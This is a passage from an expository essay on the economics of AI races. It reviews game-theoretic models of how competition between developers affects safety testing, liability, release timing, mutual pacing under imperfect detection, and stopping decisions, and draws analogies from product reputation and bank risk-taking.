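In Gan's model of three AI companies, competition is also the main reason a company avoids delay. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and the hazard externality together account for 0.75 of those points, and the contest for leadership accounts for the rest. A rule common to all three companies would lengthen development from 18 months to 69. However, Gan sets the strength of the contest so that companies choose the 18-month pace, so the breakdown explains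 a pace the model assumes rather than one measured in real companies.

A legal minimum testing period is one way to make all firms wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a powerful model with an auditor. Developers could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, which would start at 10 days and possibly rise to 90.

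If the same limits applied to the product in the model, a 10-day minimum would not affect a firm that already tests for 4.6 weeks. For a firm that would otherwise skip testing, it would cut the risk from 10 percent to 4.9 percent. A 90-day minimum would cut that risk to less than 0.02 percent, but it is longer than even a firm without rivals would choose. The proposal restricts use inside the company as well as release. This matters for any agreement to wait because Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer lag before release makes cheating more attractive by giving a firm more time to build a lead in private.

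### Who pays for a failure?

The firm counts only its own losses. Suppose a failure would do $100 billion of harm, of which the firm would pay $10 billion. If the firm had to pay for all the harm, it would test for 9.2 weeks instead of 4.6.

Making firms pay for all the harm they cause could still lead to too much testing, because customers lose out when a useful product arrives late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) derives a rule for a firm without rivals. If customers gain *C* dollars for every dollar of profit, the firm should pay the total harm divided by 1 + *C*. In this example, if *C* is 1, the firm should be liable for $50 billion. It then tests for 7.8 weeks, which is also the best choice for society when the benefit to customers is included.

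The right liability would be higher in a race than for a single firm without rivals. Part of the $50 million that a firm loses by waiting a week goes to its rivals, so society loses less than the firm does. Liability set for a single firm would not offset this extra reason to hurry.

### Two firms deciding when to release

In the model, a firm's testing time depends on its rivals' progress, but the rivals do not react to the firm's choice. Choi and colleagues study two firms that react to each other's choices. Each has a technology that may be unsafe and can release it now or test it privately for one period. A release shows for certain whether the technology is safe. If it is unsafe, it causes harm once and the firm withdraws it. A private test never raises a false alarm but may miss a danger.

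Two features of the market affect the choice. A firm that releases a safe technology early has a *first-mover advantage*, meaning it keeps more than half of the market when the other firm arrives. The risks may also be correlated because AI companies build their systems in similar ways, so if one firm's technology is unsafe, the other's is more likely to be unsafe too.

Suppose each technology has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. A firm alone in the market gains 1 per period if its technology is safe and loses 1 if it is not, and two firms split these gains and losses. If private tests are perfect, releasing early has an expected value of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 and teaches the firms nothing that a test would not. The firms would earn the most in total by waiting, but each may be tempted to release first.

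| First mover's later market share | Independent risks | Perfectly correlated risks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Both wait | Both wait |
| 70% | Both wait | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 80% | Each does what it expects the other to do | Both release early |

In the bottom right case, each firm expects 0.225 if both wait and 0.175 if both release early. If just one releases early, it expects 0.26 and the other expects 0.09. Each firm therefore releases early whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

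Correlation makes it more likely because a head start is valuable only if both technologies turn out to be safe. Otherwise, at most one firm is left, with no rival to share the market with. Both technologies are safe 20 percent of the time if their risks are independent and 45 percent of the time if their risks are perfectly correlated.

Cases where each firm copies the other are less stable. A firm that goes first alone bears the whole expected loss of 0.10, but it bears only half if its rival releases at the same time. A firm that would rather wait may therefore release because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues describe this as a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. A rumour about a rival's launch could start one, even if neither firm's technology had changed.

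A market share of 50 percent would mean that an early lead brings no lasting advantage, while 100 percent would be close to a single prize. The race to the bottom becomes more likely as the share rises, which supports the idea that more durable leads create more pressure. But in the model, even a temporary or partial lead can cause premature release.

The size of the first-mover advantage in AI is disputed. Choi and colleagues argue that early firms benefit from data about their users, from customers' reluctance to switch and from using their own AI to build the next version. Lawfare finds few of the network effects that would let a first mover stay dominant by making its product more valuable as more people use it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) predicts less of a race to the bottom where the advantage is weak or absent. Its more pessimistic analysis applies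 to perpetual races in which being first brings at least a moderate benefit and no leader is yet entrenched.

Competition may also reduce the profit each firm earns per customer, as it does in a decaying-rent race. Choi and colleagues find that a small reduction makes early release less attractive to each firm, but reduces the firms' joint interest in early release even more. In the main case they examine where a race to the bottom occurs, the reduction widens the range of conditions that produce one. Its effect on races driven by fear of missing out is mixed.

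### Waiting for a rival to test the market

Competition can also make a firm wait to see what happens to its rival's technology. If private tests are imperfect and the technologies' risks are correlated, the firm can learn about its own technology this way.

Suppose that the risks are perfectly correlated, each technology has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, private tests catch three quarters of unsafe technologies, and the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. If both firms release early, each expects a payoff of 0.10. If both test and wait, each expects only about 0.07, because a test may miss a danger. If only one releases early, it expects 0.04 and the firm that watches expects 0.16. Each firm therefore does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait.

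Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, because the firms would earn more in total if they released early. Insufficient entry tends to replace the race to the bottom as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe. When the danger is greater still, early release is no longer even in the firms' joint interest.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) finds that two firms competing for a first-mover advantage always release before the socially best date. In that model, each firm has a reason to wait because products improve with development time, but neither firm can learn from the other's accidents.

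Insufficient entry, as Choi and colleagues call it, may be good for the public. In the example, early release by both firms would cause harm 60 percent of the time, while if both wait, at least one releases an unsafe technology about 26 percent of the time. When the harm to society is large enough and the two periods matter about equally, Choi and colleagues find that society does best if neither firm releases early.

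## Can firms that keep competing restrain one another?

Choi and colleagues' race to the bottom is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each firm does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if they both waited.

Suppose the same two firms face this choice with every new product. Each could wait as long as the other has always waited. If the other ever releases early, the firm would then release early in every later round. This strategy is called a *grim trigger*. With the payoffs in the earlier example, a firm that releases early gains 0.035 once and then loses 0.05 in every later round, so waiting is better if each round counts for at least 41 percent as much as the one before it. That weight reflects both the firm's impatience and the chance that there is no next round. The threat is credible because a firm that expects its rival to release early does best by releasing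 early too.

The rival also has to notice an early release. If that took four rounds, the firm that cheated would collect the extra 0.035 four times before the punishment began. For restraint to hold, each round would then have to count for at least 80 percent as much as the one before.

### A known last round

Suppose both firms know that the tenth product will be their last. In the tenth round, neither has a future to protect, so both release early. In the ninth, each knows the other will release early in the tenth regardless, so waiting earns no reward and both release early again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so neither firm ever waits. An uncertain ending weakens restraint much less. If each product had an even chance of being the last, and the firms cared about the next round, if it happened, as much as this one, the next round would have 50 percent of this one's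 weight and the firms could still wait.

A race for one decisive prize has a last round by definition. If the competitors can foresee that round, they cannot use later profits to reward each other for restraint. A race for temporary profits may have no last round, which is the main argument against the view that such a race must produce steady corner-cutting.

The unravelling also depends on the firms being in a prisoner's dilemma. In some of Choi and colleagues' cases, each firm does what it expects the other to do. Waiting is then an equilibrium even in the last round, so the firms can wait without threats if each is confident that the other will wait too. Some writers doubt that the dilemma describes AI. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that it describes nuclear arms races but denies that it describes AI.

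A firm can sometimes slow its rivals without threatening them. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, when one firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. But making such a commitment credible is difficult.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in the month that several heads of AI companies endorsed pacing. They ask when two profit-seeking firms would pace without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), can change it at any moment, and pays nothing to go faster. Its capability, *A*, is the sum of its past progress, measured so that a year at full speed adds one unit.

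A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. It represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, and the firms cannot affect it. Both firms face a disaster hazard, λ, only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and λ may rise with the distance between them. During a pause, the hazard persists until the threshold catches up with that firm. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

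Until then, firm *i* earns profit at the rate

exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ),

where *j* is its rival and α is larger than β. Its own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. Suppose that α is 0.5 and β is 0.44. A year of full-speed progress by one firm then raises its own profit by 65 percent and cuts its rival's by 36 percent. If both make that progress, each gains only 6 percent. Most of what a firm gains by advancing comes at its rival's expense, as one would expect in a race for temporary profits.

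### Would both firms be better off pacing?

The first question is what the firms would prefer if they had to move together. They start level with each other and exactly on the safety threshold, and the hazard is the same at any distance above it.

If both race, profits grow at α − β a year, but each year carries the hazard λ of losing everything. With a discount rate *r*, each dollar of current yearly profit is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)). If both pace, profits grow more slowly, at *g*(α − β), and there is no hazard. Each dollar is then worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)). Pacing is better if its denominator is smaller, which simplifies to

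λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left-hand side is the risk that both firms avoid by slowing down, and the right-hand side is the growth they give up. The discount rate cancels out. In the example α − β is 0.06, so if safety advances at half speed (*g* = 0.5), pacing lowers growth by 3 percentage points a year, and the firms are better off pacing if the hazard is above 3 percent a year.

This comparison does not show what the firms will do, since neither can choose for the other.

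### Racing, pacing or either

Fudenberg and Koh study two strategies. A firm using the *racing* strategy always goes at full speed. Under the *pacing* strategy, firms that are tied race up to the safety threshold and then advance along it. If they are tied but somewhat above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. A follower races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to stop and let it.

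With a constant hazard, two cutoffs determine which strategies are equilibria. The lower is (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 3 percent in the example, and the upper is (1 − *g*)α, or 25 percent. The table gives the firm's value per dollar of current yearly profit, at a discount rate of 10 percent.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which strategies are equilibria |
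|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.0 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 5% | 11.1 | 14.3 | Both |
| 20% | 4.2 | 14.3 | Both |
| 30% | 2.9 | 14.3 | Pacing only |

Below the lower cutoff, no threat can keep both firms pacing permanently. A firm that races alone runs the same risk as if both were racing, because the danger depends only on the more capable firm, and a pacing rival takes no more of its profit than a racing one would. The firm can therefore always get at least the value of racing, which here is higher than the value of pacing. Two firms that had to move together would also race in this region, so competition is not really the cause of the risk.

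Between the cutoffs, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. A firm that slows down together with its rival loses growth of (1 − *g*)α a year but recovers (1 − *g*)β, because the rival takes less of its business. A firm that slows down alone loses the full (1 − *g*)α. At a hazard of 20 percent, racing destroys about 70 percent of what each firm could be worth, yet neither can avoid that loss by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, a leader that paces until its racing rival catches up is about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had kept racing.

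Above the upper cutoff, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain from briefly staying at the safety threshold even if its rival kept racing. The risk it would avoid outweighs the lead it would lose.

If the hazard instead rises with the distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh apply the cutoffs to an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

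Unlike the testing model, their results support the claim that continuing competition for temporary profits may produce no excess risk. But they don't imply that it will produce none, because the middle region is wide in this example and nothing in the model ensures that firms reach the better equilibrium. RAND, a research organisation, is more pessimistic. Its model of international competition over AGI suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration.

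### What makes pacing easier or harder

Faster safety research helps. If the threshold moved at a speed of 0.8 instead of 0.5, firms would give up less growth by pacing, and the cutoffs would fall from 3 and 25 percent to 1.2 and 10 percent. Reducing the hazard itself can make a disaster more likely. If engineers cut the hazard above the threshold from 5 percent a year to 2 percent, pacing firms, which ran no risk before, would prefer to race, and the probability of a disaster within 20 years would rise from zero to 33 percent.

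Firms can also wait too long for a pause to be worthwhile. At a hazard of 5 percent, two level firms above the threshold pause only if safety can catch up within about 3.6 years. If it would take longer, they race forever, because pausing would sacrifice too much growth and still leave them exposed for much of the time.

Firms can also use a grim trigger, in which they pace until one departs from the plan and then race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this works under the same condition as the joint comparison, which is that both firms always value pacing at least as much as racing. Below that cutoff, the threat to race is believable because racing is itself an equilibrium.

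A rival that has fallen hopelessly behind poses no threat to its competitors. Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If technological supremacy is valuable enough, the pact can prevent a race only when the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Sharing technology keeps the laggard able to resume racing if the leader breaks the agreement, a safeguard that a promise of money would not provide.

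Cooperation between firms can be unsafe for everyone else. In the example, at a hazard of 5 percent, the firms also have an equilibrium in which they take turns developing beyond the safety threshold, and both earn more than by pacing. When they weigh the risk of a disaster, the firms count only their own lost profits. If they also counted some of the harm to others, pacing would be easier to sustain.

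### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

Fudenberg and Koh model internal use before release as a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. In their model, rivals see only what a firm has deployed, and both the profits and the danger begin at deployment.

A firm that secretly abandons pacing can race until its rival finds out. With *g* at 0.5 and a detection lag of one year, it gains a lead worth half a year of full-speed progress. The rival then races too, but since both firms are now at full speed, the cheat keeps its lead until a disaster strikes.

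Their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing survives in the example.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 4% | 7 months |
| 5% | 14 months |
| 10% | 3.9 years |
| 25% or more | Pacing survives any lag |

Secrecy does the most damage when the hazard is barely high enough to justify pacing. The firms then gain little from cooperating, so even a small private lead can tempt them to stop. These figures probably understate the problem, because undeployed systems are harmless in the model.

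Firms can benefit from giving up their own secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, inside each company to track its internal progress. This could make pacing possible without a common rule like the one in Gan's model, as long as the firms believe the evaluator and expect each other to pace.

### Stopping for good

In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, first circulated in July 2026, each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and it can never restart. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped. A firm that stops keeps earning profits from what it has already built, though its rival may erode them by continuing.

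Suppose two firms are level and one considers developing a little further while the other stands still. Under the main stopping condition, the firm considering further development should stop if the proportional increase in its profit would be no greater than the hazard. For example, it should stop if another month of development would raise all its future profits by 2 percent but carry a 3 percent risk of ruin.

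If firms immediately see each other stop, the technology does not advance past the first point at which this condition holds in any equilibrium. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and want to stop too. The technology also never stops short of the point a monopolist would choose.

These stopping points can be far apart. In one version of the model, firms divide a market according to their relative technology, and the hazard starts at 20 percent a year and doubles about every 21 months. With a moderately strong link between technology and market share, a firm whose rival stayed at its starting level of technology would stop after 1.9 years, when the probability of disaster has reached 44 percent. Two equally advanced rivals can continue for 3.5 years, when the probability has reached 78 percent. If the market split evenly regardless of technology, the two stopping points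 would be the same.

### Waiting for the other firm to stop

If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the first to stop loses ground in the meantime and remains exposed to the danger its rival creates. If the delay is long enough, racing forever is an equilibrium. With a shorter delay, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would rather stop second, so they may race past the safe stopping point while each waits for the other. Fudenberg and Koh show that once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay.

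In the numerical example, the hazard rate is 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if firms take more than 15 years on average to notice that another firm has stopped. When the danger is this extreme, slow detection alone is a weak obstacle to stopping.

Distrust is a stronger obstacle. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be unwilling to stop under any circumstances. Firms that are willing to stop can do so together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival responds sooner. But a firm also loses less by breaking an agreement to stop together, since it can keep racing until it has confirmed that the other really stopped.

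The table applies their formulas to the same example when each firm believes there is only a 9 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop.

| Average time to notice a stop | What willing firms do |
|---|---|
| 2 years | Either stop together or race for ever |
| 1 year | Always race for ever |
| 3 months | Race for ever at most 45% of the time |

Cutting the detection delay from two years to one removes the only way of stopping that works at two years, and the other way works only if detection is much faster. Partly improving transparency could therefore make this race worse. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can pause and resume and have no such doubts about each other, a shorter delay never hurts.

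Mutual restraint requires only a little trust because the danger is so great. If detection takes three months, firms will certainly race forever if they think there is less than a 6 percent chance that a rival is willing to hold back. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, that threshold would be 16 percent.

### Nothing left to lose

The July version of the paper also considers danger that remains after everyone has stopped, perhaps because systems already in use could still cause a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm then compares the proportional gain in profit with λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ′ is how much the hazard rises with further progress. The firm faces the existing hazard whether or not it stops, so only the increase counts against continuing.

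Suppose another year of progress would raise profits by 7 percent and add 1 percentage point to the yearly hazard, and the discount rate is 5 percent. If the hazard is already 5 percent, the firm needs a profit gain of at least 0.01/(0.05 + 0.05), or 10 percent, to continue, so it stops. If the hazard is already 15 percent, it needs only 0.01/(0.05 + 0.15), or 5 percent, so it continues. A higher existing hazard makes the firm more willing to add risk because its future profits are worth less.

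### Future profits as a reward for quality

Customers can also discipline a firm. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, study firms that promise high quality to buyers who cannot check it before paying and cannot enforce the promise in court. A firm that cheats saves money once, but its customers tell everyone and it never sells a high-quality product again.

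Fear of losing customers restrains a firm only if the firm earns rents by keeping them. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of making a high-quality product, an honest firm earns no rent, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. Klein and Leffler conclude that firms keep their promises only if the price is far enough above cost that the rents on future sales are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Adam Smith made a similar point in 1776 when he attributed goldsmiths' high wages to the precious metals entrusted to them.

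The model assumes that the rent continues forever. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a firm then stays honest unless it can earn more than 21 times its yearly rent by cheating. Extending the model to a rent that shrinks by a share *d* each year changes this limit to (1 + *r*)/(*r* + *d*) times the yearly rent, where *r* is the interest rate.

| Rent shrinks each year by | Largest one-time profit from cheating that a firm would refuse |
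|---|---|
| 0% | 21 times yearly rent |
| 10% | 7 times |
| 50% | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times |

A firm whose rent is about to disappear may give in to a small temptation, even if it would resist a large one if the rent were permanent.

Reputation is probably weaker for safety than for ordinary quality, because a skipped safety test may have no visible effect for years, whereas customers notice a bad hamburger when they eat it. If customers discovered only one in ten cases of corner-cutting, each limit in the table would fall by nine tenths, to about a fifth of a year's rent when rents halve annually. Customers may also keep buying a product that mainly endangers other people. If nobody can tell which firm caused the harm, the whole industry loses trust and the guilty firm bears only a share of the loss.

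Klein and Leffler's mechanism also requires buyers to judge whether the price leaves enough rent to keep the firm honest. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* points out that buyers can do this only if they know the firm's costs.

### Does competition make banks reckless?

Banking offers a test of the idea that firms with less to lose take more risk. A bank's *charter value* is the value of its future profits, which the owners lose if the bank fails. Deposit insurance covers depositors' losses, so the insurer bears much of the cost of a failure.

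Suppose a bank can make a loan that is equally likely to earn its owners an extra $10 million or bankrupt the bank. If the bank fails, the owners lose only its charter value. If the charter value is $20 million, the gamble has an expected value of −$5 million and they refuse it. If competition has reduced the charter value to $4 million, the same gamble is worth $3 million to them and they accept it.

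Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for most of fifty years and ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. Keeley hypothesized that growing competition lowered charter values, which led banks to choose riskier assets and hold less capital to absorb losses. The study found that declining charter values were associated with greater risk.

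Later economists challenged the general conclusion. In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) reviewed the evidence, called it "mixed", and showed that concentration can make banks riskier. Banks with few competitors charge higher interest, which leaves borrowers with less of the profit from safe projects. Borrowers then have more reason to try risky ones, and more of them default. In *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007) developed a model in which banks can also hold a safe asset, and it too predicts that competition makes failure less likely.

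Competition may also make banks both more careful and more fragile. In the model in *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, competition thins banks' margins, which brings them closer to failure, and banks may respond by making safer loans. The safer loans don't fully offset the thinner margins, so banks still fail more often.

Boyd and de Nicoló's result is a good reason not to treat Keeley's as a general rule about competition. It applies less to a technology company deciding how long to test its own product, because the extra risk in their argument comes from borrowers, and the company has no obvious equivalent. Keeley's mechanism applies more directly because, like a bank, a company that harms outsiders leaves others to bear much of the loss from a failure. But the banking evidence doesn't show how strong the effect would be outside banking.

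### Which kind of decay weakens restraint?

Faster erosion of profits can make restraint easier. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a rival's progress erodes a firm's profits, and pacing slows that progress. If β rises from 0.44 to 0.48, so that each firm does more damage to the other, the lower cutoff falls from 3 percent to 1 percent because the firms have more to gain from a truce. *Racing to Ruin* has a similar result, in which stronger erosion makes stopping easier.

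Profits may also decay regardless of what the two firms do, for instance because outsiders copy their products or customers lose interest. In the model with a constant hazard, this decay works like a higher discount rate. If the firms can see each other's progress immediately, the decay doesn't affect whether they keep pacing, because it lowers the value of racing and pacing alike. If they see that progress only after a lag, a firm that cheats profits first and is punished later, when it has less profit left to lose. At a hazard of 5 percent, pacing survives a lag of up to 14 months without such decay. If profits also shrink by 18 percent a year for outside reasons, the limit falls to 4 months, and if they halve every eight months, it falls to about one month.

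However, firms can expect large future profits even when leads are short. In the earlier example of a lead that earned $5 billion a year, two firms that overtook each other twice a year were each worth about $25 billion, because each expected to lead half the time. Suppose that either could gain $3 billion by cutting corners but would lose its whole business if found out. Both would refrain if discovery were certain. If the loser of a round had to leave the industry, the leader's position would be worth only $2.4 billion, and it would cut corners. The firms would also cut corners if they kept taking turns in the lead but outsiders copied each advance so quickly that the leader earned its profit only a tenth of the time, since each firm would then be worth about $2.5 billion.

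## What happens when temporary profits come with a final prize?

A firm may earn profits from each product it releases while hoping that a later one will win the market for good. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model AI development this way in *To regulate or not*. Two teams must each complete *W* rounds of development. They share a market worth *b* in every round, and the first to complete all the rounds wins a prize of *B*, which they split if they finish together.

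A safe team spends *c* on precautions in each round. An unsafe team spends nothing on them and works *s* times as fast, so it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds and takes a larger share of the market in the meantime. However, it has a probability *p*ᵣ of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. If nobody can detect unsafe work, the teams earn the following averages per round.

- Safe against safe: *B*/(2*W*) + *b*/2 − *c*
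- Safe against unsafe: *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c*
- Unsafe against safe: (1 − *p*ᵣ)(*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1))
- Unsafe against unsafe: (1 − *p*ᵣ)(*sB*/(2*W*) + *b*/2)

A safe team with an unsafe rival never wins the final prize, so its payoff does not include *B*. The table uses Han and colleagues' values (*b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and *B* = 10,000) with a disaster risk of 60 percent.

| Rounds | Both safe (each) | Both unsafe (each) | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
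|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 1.56 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 1.05 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.6 |

With 100 rounds, the final prize is worth 100 a round and the market is worth only 4. Each team does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both were safe. As the race gets longer, the prize is spread over more rounds and matters less. Beyond 25,000 rounds, a team earns more by staying safe if its rival is safe, but still does better by being unsafe if its rival is unsafe. Both teams being safe is then an equilibrium, but they aren't guaranteed to reach it.

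Han and colleagues also include a conditional team, which starts out safe and then copies its rival's choice from the previous round. Against this team, an unsafe team earns only 0.81 a round in the longest race, less than the 1.01 it could earn by being safe. In the 100-round race it still earns about 61, because the conditional team copies it one round late and a one-round head start is enough to win the final prize.

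In the simulations, teams tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more. Unsafe teams take over short races unless the disaster risk is very high, and safe or conditional teams take over long ones. The payoffs for conditional teams may be slightly too high, because a conditional team that copies an unsafe rival faces no disaster risk of its own.

### When would a safety rule help?

In a short race, the teams' market profits hardly matter. Two safe teams earn about *B*/(2*W*) each per round, and two unsafe teams earn (1 − *p*ᵣ)*sB*/(2*W*). Two safe teams are therefore better off than two unsafe teams when *p*ᵣ is above 1 − 1/*s*.

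To find which conduct will spread, Han and colleagues compare how each strategy does against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe team wins half the prize from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe team wins the whole prize from a safe rival and half from an unsafe one. Before counting its speed and its risk, the unsafe team therefore wins three times as much on average. Safe conduct spreads only if *p*ᵣ is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe teams are 50 percent faster, this gives three zones.

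| Disaster risk | Better for the teams | What competition favours | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both unsafe | Unsafe | Teams earn less |
| 33% to 78% | Both safe | Unsafe | Teams earn more |
| Above 78% | Both safe | Safe | Little or none |

With five teams, the middle zone extends from 33 to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team that wins the prize. The boundaries stay the same if a disaster also ruins the safe teams in the race, because a safe team that is behind an unsafe one has little left to lose.

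The model's case against regulation at low risk is weaker than it looks. Two unsafe teams divide the same final prize as two safe teams, and lose it more often. They do better only because they finish in two thirds of the time and the model averages payoffs per round. That average assumes they could immediately start another equally valuable race, but a decisive prize can be won only once. If the teams cared about their total winnings, they would be better off if both were safe at any level of risk, but competition would still favour unsafe conduct up to a risk of 67 percent. Impatient teams might still prefer a fast, risky race if the risk were small enough.

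In long races, the argument that restrictions can do harm doesn't depend on the final prize. Suppose customers have a 50 percent chance in each round of discovering that a team is unsafe and not buying its product that round. With a disaster risk of 20 percent, two unsafe teams would each earn 1.2 per round and two safe teams 1.0, but each team does better by being safe, whatever its rival does. Han and colleagues conclude that monitoring can be too strict in a case like this, and that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking.

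But they measure social welfare by what the teams earn, so harm to the public doesn't count. In this example, unsafe conduct would be worse overall if each disaster cost the public more than a quarter of the market's value over the race.

The need for rules may also depend on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put the same teams in networks where each competes only with its neighbours. The results barely change if all the teams have the same number of neighbours, but if a few teams have far more connections than the rest, unsafe conduct becomes less common under almost all the conditions the researchers tested. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by concentrating on a few well-connected firms.

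### What stage prizes do to a discouraged follower

In many races for a single prize, a firm that falls behind gives up. *Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) shows how smaller prizes along the way can keep it competing. In the model, two players compete in a series of stages. Whoever puts in more effort wins the stage, and neither gets its effort back. The first to win a set number of stages receives the main prize, and each stage can also have its own prize.

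If there are no stage prizes and both players value the main prize at 10, they compete seriously only in the first stage, where their combined effort averages 10. The loser then gives up. Catching up to a tie would be worth nothing to it, because its expected effort in another stage on equal terms would equal its expected gain. The leader wins the remaining stages without effort.

| | No stage prizes | Stage prize of 1 | Stage prize of 5 |
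|---|---|---|---|
| Combined effort when level | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| Combined effort when one stage apart | 0 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Combined effort when two or more stages apart | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Chance that a player one stage behind wins the next stage | 0% | 5% | 17% |
| Chance that a player two or more stages behind wins the next stage | 0% | 50% | 50% |

A player that is one stage behind has a worse chance of winning the next stage than a player that is further back. When the gap is one stage, the leader competes hard to avoid a tie, which would eliminate the value of its lead. When the gap is wider, the next stage cannot produce a tie, so both players compete only for the stage prize, on equal terms.

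In a race to win three stages, the loser of the first stage never wins the main prize if there are no stage prizes. That firm wins it 3 percent of the time with a stage prize of 1, and 12 percent of the time with a stage prize of 5. Temporary profits can therefore keep a firm in a race it would otherwise abandon. If firms gain speed by skipping tests, two firms then keep skipping them instead of one or none.

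These players make no special effort at the end. With a stage prize of 1, level players together put in 11 units of effort whether they have one stage left or ten. Without a main prize, they would together put in 1 in every stage, whatever the gap. In this model, adding a main prize therefore produces a burst of effort whenever the players are level.

### When a small lead does not settle the contest

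A follower may also keep competing because the leader might not win. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends that model to races between two states in which luck also matters. A state's score is again its capability minus its safety. If its score is higher than its rival's by *g*, it wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mg*)), where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. If *m* is zero, each state has an even chance of winning. As *m* grows, the probability that the state with the higher score wins approaches 1.

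The effect is easiest to see when two states know that they are equally capable. If one of them lowers its safety, *s*, by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. Weighing this gain against the extra risk of disaster, as in Armstrong's model, gives *s* = 2/(*me*), where *e* is enmity. If 2/(*me*) is more than 1, both states take complete precautions. The results below are for an enmity of 0.9.

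| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Safety of two equally capable states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 (complete) |
| 4 | 60% | 0.56 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0 |

Decisiveness also determines whether it is dangerous for states to know each other's capabilities. In Armstrong's model, public knowledge can be riskier than private knowledge because close races are dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that private knowledge is riskier when the race is less decisive. In their main example, public knowledge is more dangerous only if *m* is above about 6.

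When decisiveness falls, close races quickly become less dangerous, because a tiny lead no longer brings victory and neither state gains much by sacrificing safety for one. If capabilities are private, however, most of the danger comes from states that know they are weak. The gap between winner and loser is usually wider in those races, so a slightly larger role for luck hardly changes the odds, and weak states remain almost as reckless as before.

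Sharing progress therefore seems safer among firms whose customers can easily switch than among rivals for a decisive prize. The same disclosure could help early in a contest and do harm later, if a small lead comes to matter more.

Competition before the prize is won can also add to the danger, because the eventual loser may release risky products too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that each state is then less careful, since its own precautions only partly protect it. In one case, both states' precautions matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability. If the states were already taking less than complete precautions, this competition lowers their level of safety by another 45 percent.

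### Three companies and a shared hazard

Gan applies a similar contest to three AI companies. The model covers a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable, and keeps that share throughout. A larger share gets the company to the end of the period sooner but adds to the hazard.

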